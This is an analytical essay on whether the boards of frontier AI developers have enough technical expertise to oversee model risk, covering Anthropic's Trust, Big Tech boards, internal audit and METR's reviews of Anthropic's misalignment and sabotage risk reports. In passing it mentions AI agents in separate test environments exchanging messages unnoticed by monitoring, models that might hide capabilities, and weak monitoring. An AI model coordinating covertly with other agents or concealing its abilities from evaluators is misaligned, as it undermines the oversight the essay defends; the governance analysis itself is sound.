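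Mowshowitz also says that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their special share for as long as enough of them stay, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. If so, a safety researcher among the trustees would have limited leverage today. But he expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left. The Trust may then gain the most authority when the company's leadership has the least technical knowledge, because the board may have lost Dario Amodei, its only expert, and the company may have lost the other founders whose technical judgment it has relied on.

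Anthropic argued for a broader range of expertise when it appointed Fontaine, saying that advanced AI will affect not only technology and business but also areas such as global health, international security and democratic institutions. A body that is supposed to represent everyone's interests should include people who understand those areas. Five alignment researchers would be poor judges of how AI affects a labour market, and might share blind spots.

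The Trust's original design also supports this case. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it didn't expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. Trustees would focus on long-range matters, such as whether the company's leaders have good reasons to test models carefully instead of racing to be first to market. They do this mainly by choosing directors, who in turn choose the chief executive. A role that far removed from testing requires good judgment about people and incentives, and Bernanke or Shah may well be better at that than most researchers.

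I find this argument fairly persuasive for four of the five trustees, but much weaker as a reason to have no expert at all. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the board would benefit from trustees with "deep expertise" in areas central to its mission, and AI safety is surely one of them. Choosing directors well is also partly a technical matter. If the trustees wanted to put a safety researcher on the board, they would have to tell an outstanding candidate from a merely famous one. The founders are best placed to advise them, but the new director would have to oversee those same founders.

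The Trust's existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board, and Zinner reports that trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit. Such a group tends to choose people it knows how to assess. Four trustees from health, security policy, economics and physics can keep choosing excellent people from neighbouring fields for years and may never appoint an AI researcher, even if they have nothing against doing so.

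Another argument for generalists applies more to the board than to the Trust. Anthropic's chief executive is a researcher surrounded by other researchers, whereas most companies are run by managers who need outsiders to explain the technology. Another machine-learning expert on the board would therefore duplicate expertise the company already has in abundance. The chief executive lacks long experience of running a huge public company, selling to regulated industries or dealing with governments, which Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan can supply.

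A chief executive who is a researcher needs less technical advice from the board, and is less likely to make an honest mistake about a model because he doesn't understand it. But directors also have to supervise him, and his expertise makes that harder. If he knows far more about the subject than they do, he will win nearly every technical argument, including the ones where he is wrong. He may believe that the safeguards are good enough partly because he badly wants to release the model, and directors without his training would find it very hard to tell. A more expert chief executive therefore increases the board's need for someone who can disagree with him on technical questions.

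Anthropic could add a safety researcher without replacing any of its present directors or trustees. The Trust had an empty seat of its own in November and, a few weeks earlier, the right to fill one on the board. A researcher on the board could vote and take part in the discussion when management presents its evidence. As a trustee, the same person would be better protected from financial pressure, since trustees hold no equity, but would have less direct access to that evidence. If the trustees can fill only one of these seats with a researcher, that person would probably do more good on the board.

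## Boards at Google, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and other developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly AI companies, but most other frontier models come from companies with other large businesses. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also runs YouTube and a driverless-car service. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft sells cloud computing and office software. SpaceX, which launches rockets, took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI, the maker of Grok, in February 2026. Each company has a single board overseeing all its businesses, so directors have to divide their time between worrying test results and other matters.

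One possible advantage of this arrangement is that Alphabet's directors can probably afford to hold back a model for a month more easily than Anthropic's can. Search and related advertising brought in more than half of Alphabet's revenue in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's shareholder votes. But Google is building its Gemini models into Search and most of its other products, so this advantage may not last.

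### Who sits on the four boards

Public companies describe their directors in proxy statements, which they send to shareholders before the annual vote. No independent director on the boards of Google, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceX is clearly an expert in machine learning or AI safety.

| Company | Directors | Independent | Closest to research-level knowledge | Board committee for AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
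| Alphabet | 10 | 7 | A computer scientist, a chemist who uses AI, and two founders | Risk and compliance, "as needed" |
| Meta | 12 | 11 | Founders of software companies | Probably risk and strategy |
| Microsoft | 11 from December 8, 2026 | 10 | The chief executive, an engineer | At least one, according to a shareholder group |
| SpaceX | 9 after its share offering | 6 | Engineers from other fields | None listed in its prospectus |

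Among these developers, Alphabet comes closest to having technical AI expertise on its board. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that its chair, John Hennessy, is a computer science professor at Stanford and a winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. He won it for work on processor design, not machine learning. Still, chip designers have argued for decades about benchmarks that make a product look better than it is, so he would probably be quick to ask what a test score measures.

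Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, runs a laboratory at Caltech that engineers enzymes, partly with AI. She doesn't study how AI models fail, but her laboratory experience could help Alphabet's board judge whether a model's advice would get a novice through the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon.

The three directors closest to Google's models are insiders, not independent directors. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, both have master's degrees in computer science, and Brin has worked directly on Gemini in recent years. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, is an engineer by training.

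Microsoft's shareholders will vote on its board on December 8, 2026, according to the company's *Annual Meeting* page. Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, and Disney's finance chief, Hugh Johnston, are leaving, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*. Emma Walmsley is also not seeking re-election, which leaves 11 nominees, ten of them independent, according to 凤凰网's *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (2026). At least five of the 11 built their careers in corporate finance, banking or accounting. They should be good at questioning AI revenue forecasts, but none of the five has a research background in AI.

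Meta's 12 directors include several people who have built software. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* lists Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote an early web browser; Andrew Houston, who co-founded Dropbox; and Patrick Collison, who co-founded Stripe. Other directors come from energy trading, consulting, diplomacy and mixed martial arts. None is known for research in machine learning or AI safety.

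The engineering expertise on SpaceX's board is mostly in hardware. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its share offering, named eight directors. Steve Jurvetson once designed chips at Hewlett-Packard, Randy Glein worked on satellites, and Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, trained in mechanical engineering and applied mathematics. Luke Nosek, an investor with a degree in computer engineering, sat on the board of the AI laboratory DeepMind before Google bought it, which gave him useful experience overseeing AI researchers, though he has not been one himself. Days after the offering, SpaceX added another investor, Roelof Botha, to its board (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO*, 2026).

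SpaceX also counts Donald Harrison as an independent director, although he is Google's president of global partnerships. He may know something about how Google handles its models, but his job is making deals, and he has a conflict of interest whenever the board discusses competition with Gemini.

### What counts as technology expertise

Proxy statements often include a table or chart showing how many directors have experience in areas such as finance, leadership and technology. Alphabet's "Technology & Innovation" category covers anyone with a significant background in technology, whether from a technology-related business, a university or a research institution. A venture capitalist and a machine-learning researcher would both qualify.

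The individual biographies aren't much more help. Alphabet credits John Doerr, a venture capitalist, with "in-depth knowledge of the technology sector", and uses nearly the same words for Robin Washington, who has spent most of her career as a finance executive. It doesn't use the phrase for Hennessy or Arnold. It credits Hennessy with developing technology businesses, including the chip company MIPS Technologies, and Arnold with managing a research group. A reader going by the phrase alone could easily take Washington for more of a technologist than Hennessy or Arnold.

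Microsoft credits John Collison with "deep expertise in technology" (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*). The praise is fair, since he has spent his adult life building payment software, but shareholders can't tell from it whether he could judge how hard a team had tried to bring out a model's hacking abilities.

Companies write these descriptions to show shareholders that their directors understand the business, so the categories reflect knowledge of products, customers and competitors. That knowledge matters for most of a board's work. For judging model risk, it would be more useful to know which directors have trained a frontier model, tested one for dangerous abilities or published research on either. Their biographies suggest that almost no directors at any of the four companies have done any of these things.

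### Which committee handles AI risk

In October 2025, Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee its main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Alphabet doesn't mention AI in its proxy statement's list of the committee's duties, but writes elsewhere in the statement that the committee's work includes risks related to AI "as needed".

The committee's three members are Roger Ferguson, Washington and Marty Chávez. Ferguson, the chair, is an economist and a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve. Chávez has a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in medical information sciences, and was both chief information officer and chief financial officer at Goldman Sachs. He is probably the best equipped of the three to question a technical report. Hennessy and Arnold sit on the nominating and governance committee instead, although any director may attend any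 committee's meetings. The risk committee was less than three months old at the end of 2025 and had met once.

A shareholder group led by a Canadian church pension plan proposed writing AI oversight into the charter of Alphabet's audit committee. The group complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' charters in October 2025, and that it was unclear whether the board formally oversaw AI risk. It also pointed out that Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast had each assigned AI oversight to at least one committee.

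Alphabet replied that the whole board is responsible for AI, that it discusses AI strategy regularly and at length, and that broad charters let committees adapt as risks change. This position has some merit, because AI affects nearly everything Google does and directors who delegate it to a committee may stop thinking about it themselves. But "AI strategy" also includes how much to spend on data centres and how to compete with OpenAI, so a board could discuss it at length without hearing a new model's safety test results.

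The company also argued that the board's "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" made the change unnecessary. It cited the founders and the chief executive, along with directors who had led universities and other large organisations. The founders and Pichai know the technology well, but Pichai runs the company and none of the three is independent. Their knowledge helps the board set strategy but is much less reassuring when the board has to check management's work.

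Only 3.73% of the votes cast supported the proposal. Page and Brin hold 52.7% of the voting power, so their opposition was enough to defeat it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that support was still only about 11.5% without the special shares held by the founders and other insiders. It also estimates that Hennessy and Arnold had the lowest support of any directors among the remaining shareholders. Those shareholders were probably protesting against the governance committee the two sit on rather than against scientists, but the result suggests that technical knowledge doesn't win a director many votes.

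The other companies have published less about AI risk in particular. Meta (2026) describes its risk and strategy committee as overseeing "core strategic business risks and opportunities", which may or may not include the danger from a new model. At Microsoft, AI risk may fall to the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which oversees environmental sustainability and corporate social responsibility. SpaceX planned only two committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations, and neither had a stated duty on AI. Its board oversees risk as a whole, so the directors responsible for Grok's risks must also consider rockets and satellites.

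### Expert councils inside the company

These companies get most of their technical judgment from employees. Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, has a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council that focuses on extreme risks from future systems. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who has studied the dangers of advanced AI for much of his career, has led the AGI Safety Council.

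Under the February 2025 version of DeepMind's safety framework, testers look for early signs that a model is approaching a threshold for dangerous capabilities. If they find any, staff write a response plan, which one of DeepMind's councils or Google's Trust & Compliance Council reviews and approves. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, co-chairs the Trust & Compliance Council and also oversees the teams responsible for responsible AI development.

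Such a council is better than almost any board at the technical part of the job. Its members work on AI full time, can look at raw results and question the testers the same afternoon, and may see a problem months before a launch. A part-time director with the same training would struggle to do the same.

But the members work for the company whose models they review, and their careers depend on its executives. A council can tell management that a model is too dangerous, but it has no vote on the board and cannot replace anyone if management disagrees. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, consists of directors and can halt a release.

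Alphabet's directors receive some information from inside Google. Management assesses risks across the company every year and reports on critical risks, and Alphabet says its internal AI oversight committees include both board members and senior managers. The risk committee can also demand access to any record or employee, so its members could question Legg or the testers directly.

Alphabet seems to have no rule that directors must be told when a model reaches a danger threshold, or when a council and an executive disagree. Its description of the board's role in risk oversight doesn't include one. Anthropic's policy requires management to send its decisions on risk reports to the board and the Trust. Without a similar rule, Alphabet's directors depend on an executive to decide that a matter is serious enough to mention, and an annual assessment could easily miss several new models.

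OpenAI's deployment safety board was also an internal expert body, and according to Toner, Altman gave the outside directors a false account of its decisions. Alphabet's directors could guard against this by getting each council's decisions in writing directly from the council.

### Scoring what companies promise

The broadest comparison of board oversight is the December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and explained each score with quotations from the framework.

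Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were among the developers that scored 10% or less on oversight by a board-level risk committee. Only OpenAI, Naver and Anthropic scored higher.

Companies could improve their governance fairly easily, because changes such as writing a committee into a policy don't need the scientific breakthroughs that measuring a new model's risk might. A developer that matched its peers' best governance practice on every criterion would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. This was the largest such gap in any of the study's four areas.

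These scores measure written commitments to oversight, not expertise. A company could match Naver's 90% with a risk committee of accountants, so the score doesn't show whether Naver's directors understand machine learning. Alphabet's chair is a Turing Award winner, yet Google DeepMind's framework scored close to zero. Stelling and colleagues also caution that companies may not act on their documented commitments, and that they scored whether commitments were present rather than how good they were.

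Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and its board and trustees must now approve certain risk reports. The xAI framework now belongs to a business inside SpaceX, with a different board. Alphabet's new risk committee might not raise Google's score, because the study counted only what companies put in their frameworks.

California law has also given these documents more force. The state requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate that framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines should make a promise of board oversight more credible, but it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise very little.

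### Founders who can outvote the board

At three of these companies, an expert director would have limited power even with perfect information. Page and Brin control Alphabet's shareholder votes, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta's. At SpaceX, Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Only holders of a special class of shares can remove him from the board, and he was due to own most of those shares after the offering. Directors mostly have to rely on persuasion when they can't replace the chief executive but he, or a founder who backs him, can replace them.

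Musk also has a large personal stake in the growth of AI. One of his awards, of about 302 million shares, vests only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The directors who certify that he has met those targets would also have to tell him if a model were too dangerous to release.

An expert director could still have some influence at a company whose founder controls the vote, because the founder may listen to a scientist they respect and a public resignation would embarrass them. But the case for an expert director is strongest at Microsoft, where no founder controls the vote and the independent directors could realistically overrule or replace the chief executive. None of the 11 people on its ballot this December is a machine-learning researcher.

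## Advisers, internal auditors and outside evaluators

A board with no machine-learning researchers among its members can still employ them, hire them as consultants or read what they publish. Boards deal with most specialised subjects this way. Most directors of an insurance company could not price its policies themselves, so they rely on people who can. If the same approach works for AI models, a frontier developer could choose experienced generalists as directors and get its technical judgment elsewhere.

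How useful an expert is to a board depends on who chooses the expert, who pays, what the expert gets to see, and who receives the report. If management controls all of these, the expert may add little to what management would have told the board anyway.

### What the law protects

Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the corporate code lets directors rely on other people's knowledge. Gesser and colleagues explain that the law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from experts whom the company selected with reasonable care. The directors must also reasonably believe that the matter is within that person's competence. Meeting these conditions gives them a defence against claims of carelessness.

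A generalist board therefore has no legal duty to understand elicitation. It can rely on the people who ran the tests, as long as it has no good reason to distrust them. The section covers a company's own chief scientist as well as an independent laboratory, so directors may gain little legal protection by paying for an outside opinion.

Reliance on an expert is a defence in duty-of-care cases, but it doesn't protect directors who acted disloyally or in bad faith. Delaware courts can treat a complete failure to set up any oversight as bad faith, so directors who never arranged to hear about safety incidents couldn't defend themselves by saying that no expert had warned them. The defence also covers only advice within the expert's field. A security consultant can tell directors how long a break-in took, but the board must decide whether the benefits of a release justify the danger.

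The bigger limit is that the law protects directors, not the people a model might harm. If the head of testing tells a board that 50 failed attempts at a harmful task prove a model is safe, and the directors believe it, a court would probably excuse them. The model could still succeed at the task one time in 17.

### Employees and consultants at OpenAI

OpenAI has used employees and consultants to advise its board's safety committee. Schuett has proposed internal audit, and Anthropic has submitted its risk reports to an outside evaluator, METR.

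| Arrangement | Who chooses the expert | Who pays | What the expert sees | Who gets the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees on OpenAI's committee, 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Models and raw test results | The committee |
| Consultants to OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not public | Not public |
| Internal audit, as Schuett proposes it | Ideally the board | The company | Company records, meetings and staff | The board |
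| METR's October 2026 review | Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic, then the public |

OpenAI put five senior employees on the first version of its Safety and Security Committee: chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the heads of preparedness (Aleksander Madry), safety systems (Lilian Weng), alignment science (John Schulman) and security (Matt Knight). They knew OpenAI's models better than any outside adviser could have, and if a director doubted a test result, one of them could have looked at the raw data the same day.

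But these five people ran many of the safety processes that the committee was supposed to evaluate. Someone who has spent a year building a monitoring system can explain it well but is in a poor position to tell the board that it doesn't work, particularly with the chief executive present.

Directors can make staff briefings more useful without technical training. They can meet the head of testing without the chief executive present, ask two teams the same question separately, and request dissenting views in writing. Employees are sometimes very frank, as Murati was in 2023, but her evidence reached the outside directors by disappearing email, which is a poor substitute for a routine way to hear bad news.

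OpenAI also said in 2024 that it would retain outside experts to support the committee, and named two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Joyce was already advising the company on security. OpenAI hasn't said publicly how much either man saw, or whether they reported to the committee or to management.

Both men were experts in what the committee needed least help with, especially once Nakasone joined it a few weeks later. None of the directors then on the committee could judge whether testers had brought out a model's full ability or whether a model was hiding something, and OpenAI named no outsider who could. Its announcement mentioned other safety and technical experts without identifying them, so it may have consulted someone who could.

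Consultants can be valuable because they have seen how other organisations fail. But a consultant hired by the company answers the company's questions and usually wants the contract renewed. The committee could get better advice for the same money if it hired the consultants itself, chose what they examined, and received their findings before management did.

### An internal audit team that reports to the board

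An internal audit team consists of employees who check whether a company's risk management works and report to the board instead of to management. Schuett argued in 2023 that frontier developers need such a team. He found no sign in public information that any of them had one.

His proposal builds on the "three lines" model, which is common in banking. The first line is the people who make the product and are responsible for its risks. At an AI developer, they would include the researchers training a model. The second line, such as a risk or safety department, helps and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of day-to-day work. The board gets estimates of risk from a chief risk officer and advice from the head of internal audit on how far to trust those estimates.

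According to Schuett, the team could examine how the company decides which dangerous abilities to test for, and sit in on discussions of the results to challenge convenient interpretations. It could try to predict later test results from early ones, which would show how much the tests reveal about a model's behaviour elsewhere. It could also hire outside hackers to attack the company's systems. Auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company really follows its safety framework, because people under pressure to release a model may complete the formal steps without doing the underlying work.

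This last task might have made a difference at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when an auditor could have found the gap in monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face by comparing a list of current evaluations with a list of monitored ones. That comparison takes access and persistence but only a modest knowledge of machine learning. Schuett also wants the audit team to serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, which could have given a worried engineer a safe way to report the agents' messages in May.

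Schuett acknowledges that auditors annoy busy people and slow decisions down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, adding weeks or months. He regards this as good for society and possibly for OpenAI, because rushed releases are expensive too. Executives can also win auditors over informally, even when the auditors are formally independent. The benefits depend on the people in the team, and Schuett found few candidates who knew both AI and internal audit. He suggests that companies train auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing.

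Research on other industries links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Fraud is also easier to define than a failure to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Auditors can check whether testers followed a method, but as Schuett admits, the field has hardly any settled methods.

Anthropic has tried something similar on a small scale. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against human interests on their own initiative. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by METR and the other by two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Schuett cites a team of Hubinger's that had an explicit mandate to find ways Anthropic's alignment strategy could fail. Employees like these can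 have far more technical skill than ordinary auditors, but internal auditors are supposed to report to the board.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR is a research nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews what developers write about risk. It doesn't consider itself an auditor, according to Schuett. Donations fund most of its work, and it has traditionally accepted free model access and computing credits from developers, but not fees.

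In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering its models up to July 15. In the section on misalignment, the company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company had called this risk very low in February.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument through eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do serious damage unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm if it existed. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the assessment, but its review is not independent.

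Two months later Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to Anthropic's success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

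A director who read only Anthropic's conclusion would have learned that the risk was low, which METR agreed with, but not why. The reason matters a great deal for the next model.

Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, is inclined to, and gets past the safeguards. If there is a 1% chance that the model can cause one, the total risk can't exceed 1%, even if nobody knows anything about its inclinations or the safeguards. If the chance is 50% for the next model, the same ignorance would allow a risk of up to 50%. To lower that limit to 1%, the company would need good evidence that a capable model has at most a 2% chance of being both badly inclined and able to evade the safeguards. METR's verdict implies that Anthropic didn't have evidence that strong.

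So a board could be told twice in a row that risk is "low" and be in a much worse position the second time. Safety that depends on limited ability disappears as the company improves its models. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

The director would probably also have missed a warning about monitoring. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and after seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's directors could presumably have read the same examples in the internal version, but a generalist on page 60 of a very long document is less likely to have stopped at them and drawn the same conclusion.

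Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal report, so they couldn't check whether the report was accurate. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing. METR says Anthropic's feedback didn't change the review's conclusions. The review also covered only one section of the report, and a board needs to know what its reviewer wasn't asked to examine. In this case, that included the disclosure The Next Web considered the most serious in the report: for 11 months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons hadn't been running on 133 million contractor chats.

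### Could a generalist have used it?

Directors can understand most of METR's main points without technical training. A former finance chief such as Anthropic's director Chris Liddell would recognise a business that looks healthy only because of a temporary advantage. He could ask management what will keep the risk low once the models are more capable, and when the evidence for that will be ready. He could also ask for the withheld monitoring examples and a written reply to METR's criticism of them. The board could tell management that it won't accept the models' limited ability as the main argument for low risk in the next report.

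He would have more trouble judging the answers. If management replied that it had since improved its monitoring, he couldn't easily tell whether the improvement was large enough or addressed the weakness METR had found. It would be sensible to send the reply to METR and ask, though this would be slow.

Timing is a more practical problem. The review appeared on October 20, more than nine weeks after Anthropic published its report and three months after the period the report covers. In its March review of an earlier report, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Directors deciding whether to release a model need a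 review beforehand, when the reviewer doesn't yet have that evidence from public use.

Outside reviews can still improve later decisions. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) also reviewed a revised version and expected similar changes in the public report. Directors who learned only that the company had updated the report might have assumed the update was routine.

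METR now has much more access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff members company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential information, but METR may disclose the removal and whether the findings depended on the removed information.

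In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's own directors. They could ask for the full version, and should, because the public can't check the redacted part of METR's work for them.

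In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic, and has no authority the company couldn't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR could meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size.

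These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator. They matter less if METR is a source of information for directors, because the board already has authority over the company and needs someone to tell it when to use that authority. The board could also partly address the objections by taking over the contract, so that management couldn't end METR's access after an unwelcome report. It could do little about the friendships. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, which suggests that the friendships haven't silenced it, but friends may still give each other the benefit of the doubt on close calls.

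Anthropic's trustees have a right to request a review of their own, but they don't seem to have commissioned one so far. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that they hadn't used this right for the August report. They may have thought METR's work was enough. But the trustees lack technical expertise, and a reviewer they had chosen, working from questions they had written, would have answered to them.

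### Staff of the board's own

The part-time directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have nobody to help them work through outside reviews, staff briefings and audit findings. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 of any dedicated oversight staff. The nonprofit also had no chief executive, which Not For Private Gain said was probably limiting its oversight.

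The main reported change since then is Christiano's appointment, but he has other work and can't review logs full-time. OpenAI's agreement with California already requires it to provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, so the committee shouldn't have to argue for its budget. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish specific figures for the committee's money, staff and access to technology in its annual report, so that outsiders can track them over time.

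The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion in September. Ten researchers at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million a year, or about 0.005% of that stake.

A small permanent staff could do a lot that directors and outside evaluators can't, such as reading test results as they came in, following up on an odd answer the same week, and noticing that management's account in October didn't match the one in June. If agents in separate test environments began exchanging messages, the committee's staff might hear about it in casual conversation. Kolter and Christiano would be well suited to choosing and supervising this staff. A board of generalists would find that harder, and might hire people who were loyal and hard-working but not very good at the technical work.

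### Who judges the advisers?

Under each of these arrangements, a board needs some expertise to choose its advisers, and more when they disagree. Generalist directors can check an adviser's qualifications and reputation, but a famous researcher may know little about testing, and a confident one may be wrong. If management and METR give opposite answers, directors who can't follow the argument will tend to side with management, whom they know and see every month.

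Anthropic's directors faced a similar situation in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a companion assessment, METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it.

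Defenders of advisers can reply that boards don't have to settle such disputes on the merits. A board can agree on a rule in advance, for example that the company will act as though a model has crossed a threshold if a qualified outsider finds it plausible that it has. Under that rule, the directors would have needed to read only METR's first paragraph. The rule would cause some unnecessary delays. It would also give the evaluator a lot of power, so the company would have a strong incentive to look for a more agreeable one.

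Publishing the evidence would partly remedy that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should share as much as possible of the data and methods behind their conclusions. Other scientists could then tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and she writes that a careful reader of the report can interpret its findings about as well as she can. If evaluators published their evidence, a generalist board could learn from the reactions of dozens of outside researchers, most of whom have no reason to please management.

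Directors can use reputation to choose an evaluator, because reputations build up over years and directors have time to consult them. Reputation is less useful for a decision that has to be made within the month about an unreleased model. Outside scientists won't have seen the evidence, and in METR's November assessment they couldn't have seen most of what mattered even after publication. Cotra also says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. An evaluator therefore gives the board an argument that someone has to assess, rather than simply certifying that the company meets the standard, as an accountant might.

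Putting an expert on the board doesn't remove the problem either. Gesser and colleagues warn that other directors may defer too much to a designated AI expert and stop learning about AI themselves. The generalists also still have to choose the expert. But an expert director hears management present its case and can notice that nobody has asked for a second opinion, whereas advisers usually have to wait for someone to call them.

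A board with good advisers could probably manage with one or two directors who know the field well enough to choose the advisers, question them and recognise when they are needed. If no director has that knowledge, the board can still follow cautious rules and demand outside reviews before a release, but it will depend on other people to tell it when the rules no longer fit the risk.

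## Expert directors in auditing, banking and aviation

Other industries put specialists on their boards long before AI companies did. The US Congress promoted accounting expertise after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and required risk expertise at large banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Boeing added safety experience to its board after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed. Some of these changes are more than 20 years old, so we can study their effects.

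### Three rules on specialist directors

| | Accounting | Banking | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Securities and Exchange Commission proposal, 2022 |
| Companies | Public companies | Bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets | Public companies |
| Duty | Disclose whether the audit committee has a financial expert, and explain if it has none | Put at least one experienced risk manager on the board's risk committee | Disclose any cybersecurity expertise among the directors |
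| Status | In force since 2003 | In force, with detailed rules since 2014 | Dropped in 2023 |

Only the banks must have an expert. Other public companies can leave accounting experts off the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, if they explain why. Few companies would want to give that explanation, so the rule is probably stronger than it appears.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, adopted a rule defining who counts as a financial expert (SEC 2003). The expert must understand accounting principles, internal controls and the work of an audit committee, and be able to assess how companies apply those principles to estimates and reserves. The expert must also have worked with accounts about as complex as the company's own, or actively supervised people who did. One person must meet all these requirements. The SEC refused to let a committee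 meet them by combining its members' partial knowledge.

The SEC's first draft was stricter, requiring direct experience of preparing or auditing accounts with estimates comparable to the company's own. Companies objected that few people would qualify, and that in industries such as insurance, nearly all of those who did would have ties to a competitor. In response, the SEC broadened the definition to include investment bankers, venture capitalists and financial analysts, whose work also involves reading accounts sceptically.

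AI developers face a similar shortage of experts, and the accounting rule shows what can happen when a regulator solves it by widening the definition of who counts as an expert. In a CFO Magazine survey of the 100 largest US companies, about 30% had named as their financial expert someone who evaluates accounts from outside (such as a banker), someone who had only supervised a finance department, or someone with no discernible professional experience in finance.

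The banking rule is stricter about the committee's structure. The Federal Reserve's *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) requires the committee to include a member who has identified, assessed and managed risks at large, complex financial firms. An independent director must chair the committee, which meets at least quarterly. The bank also needs a chief risk officer with the same kind of experience, who reports to both the committee and the chief executive. The board should therefore have someone who can understand the risk officer's reports. At Anthropic, by contrast, management has nearly all the research-level expertise.

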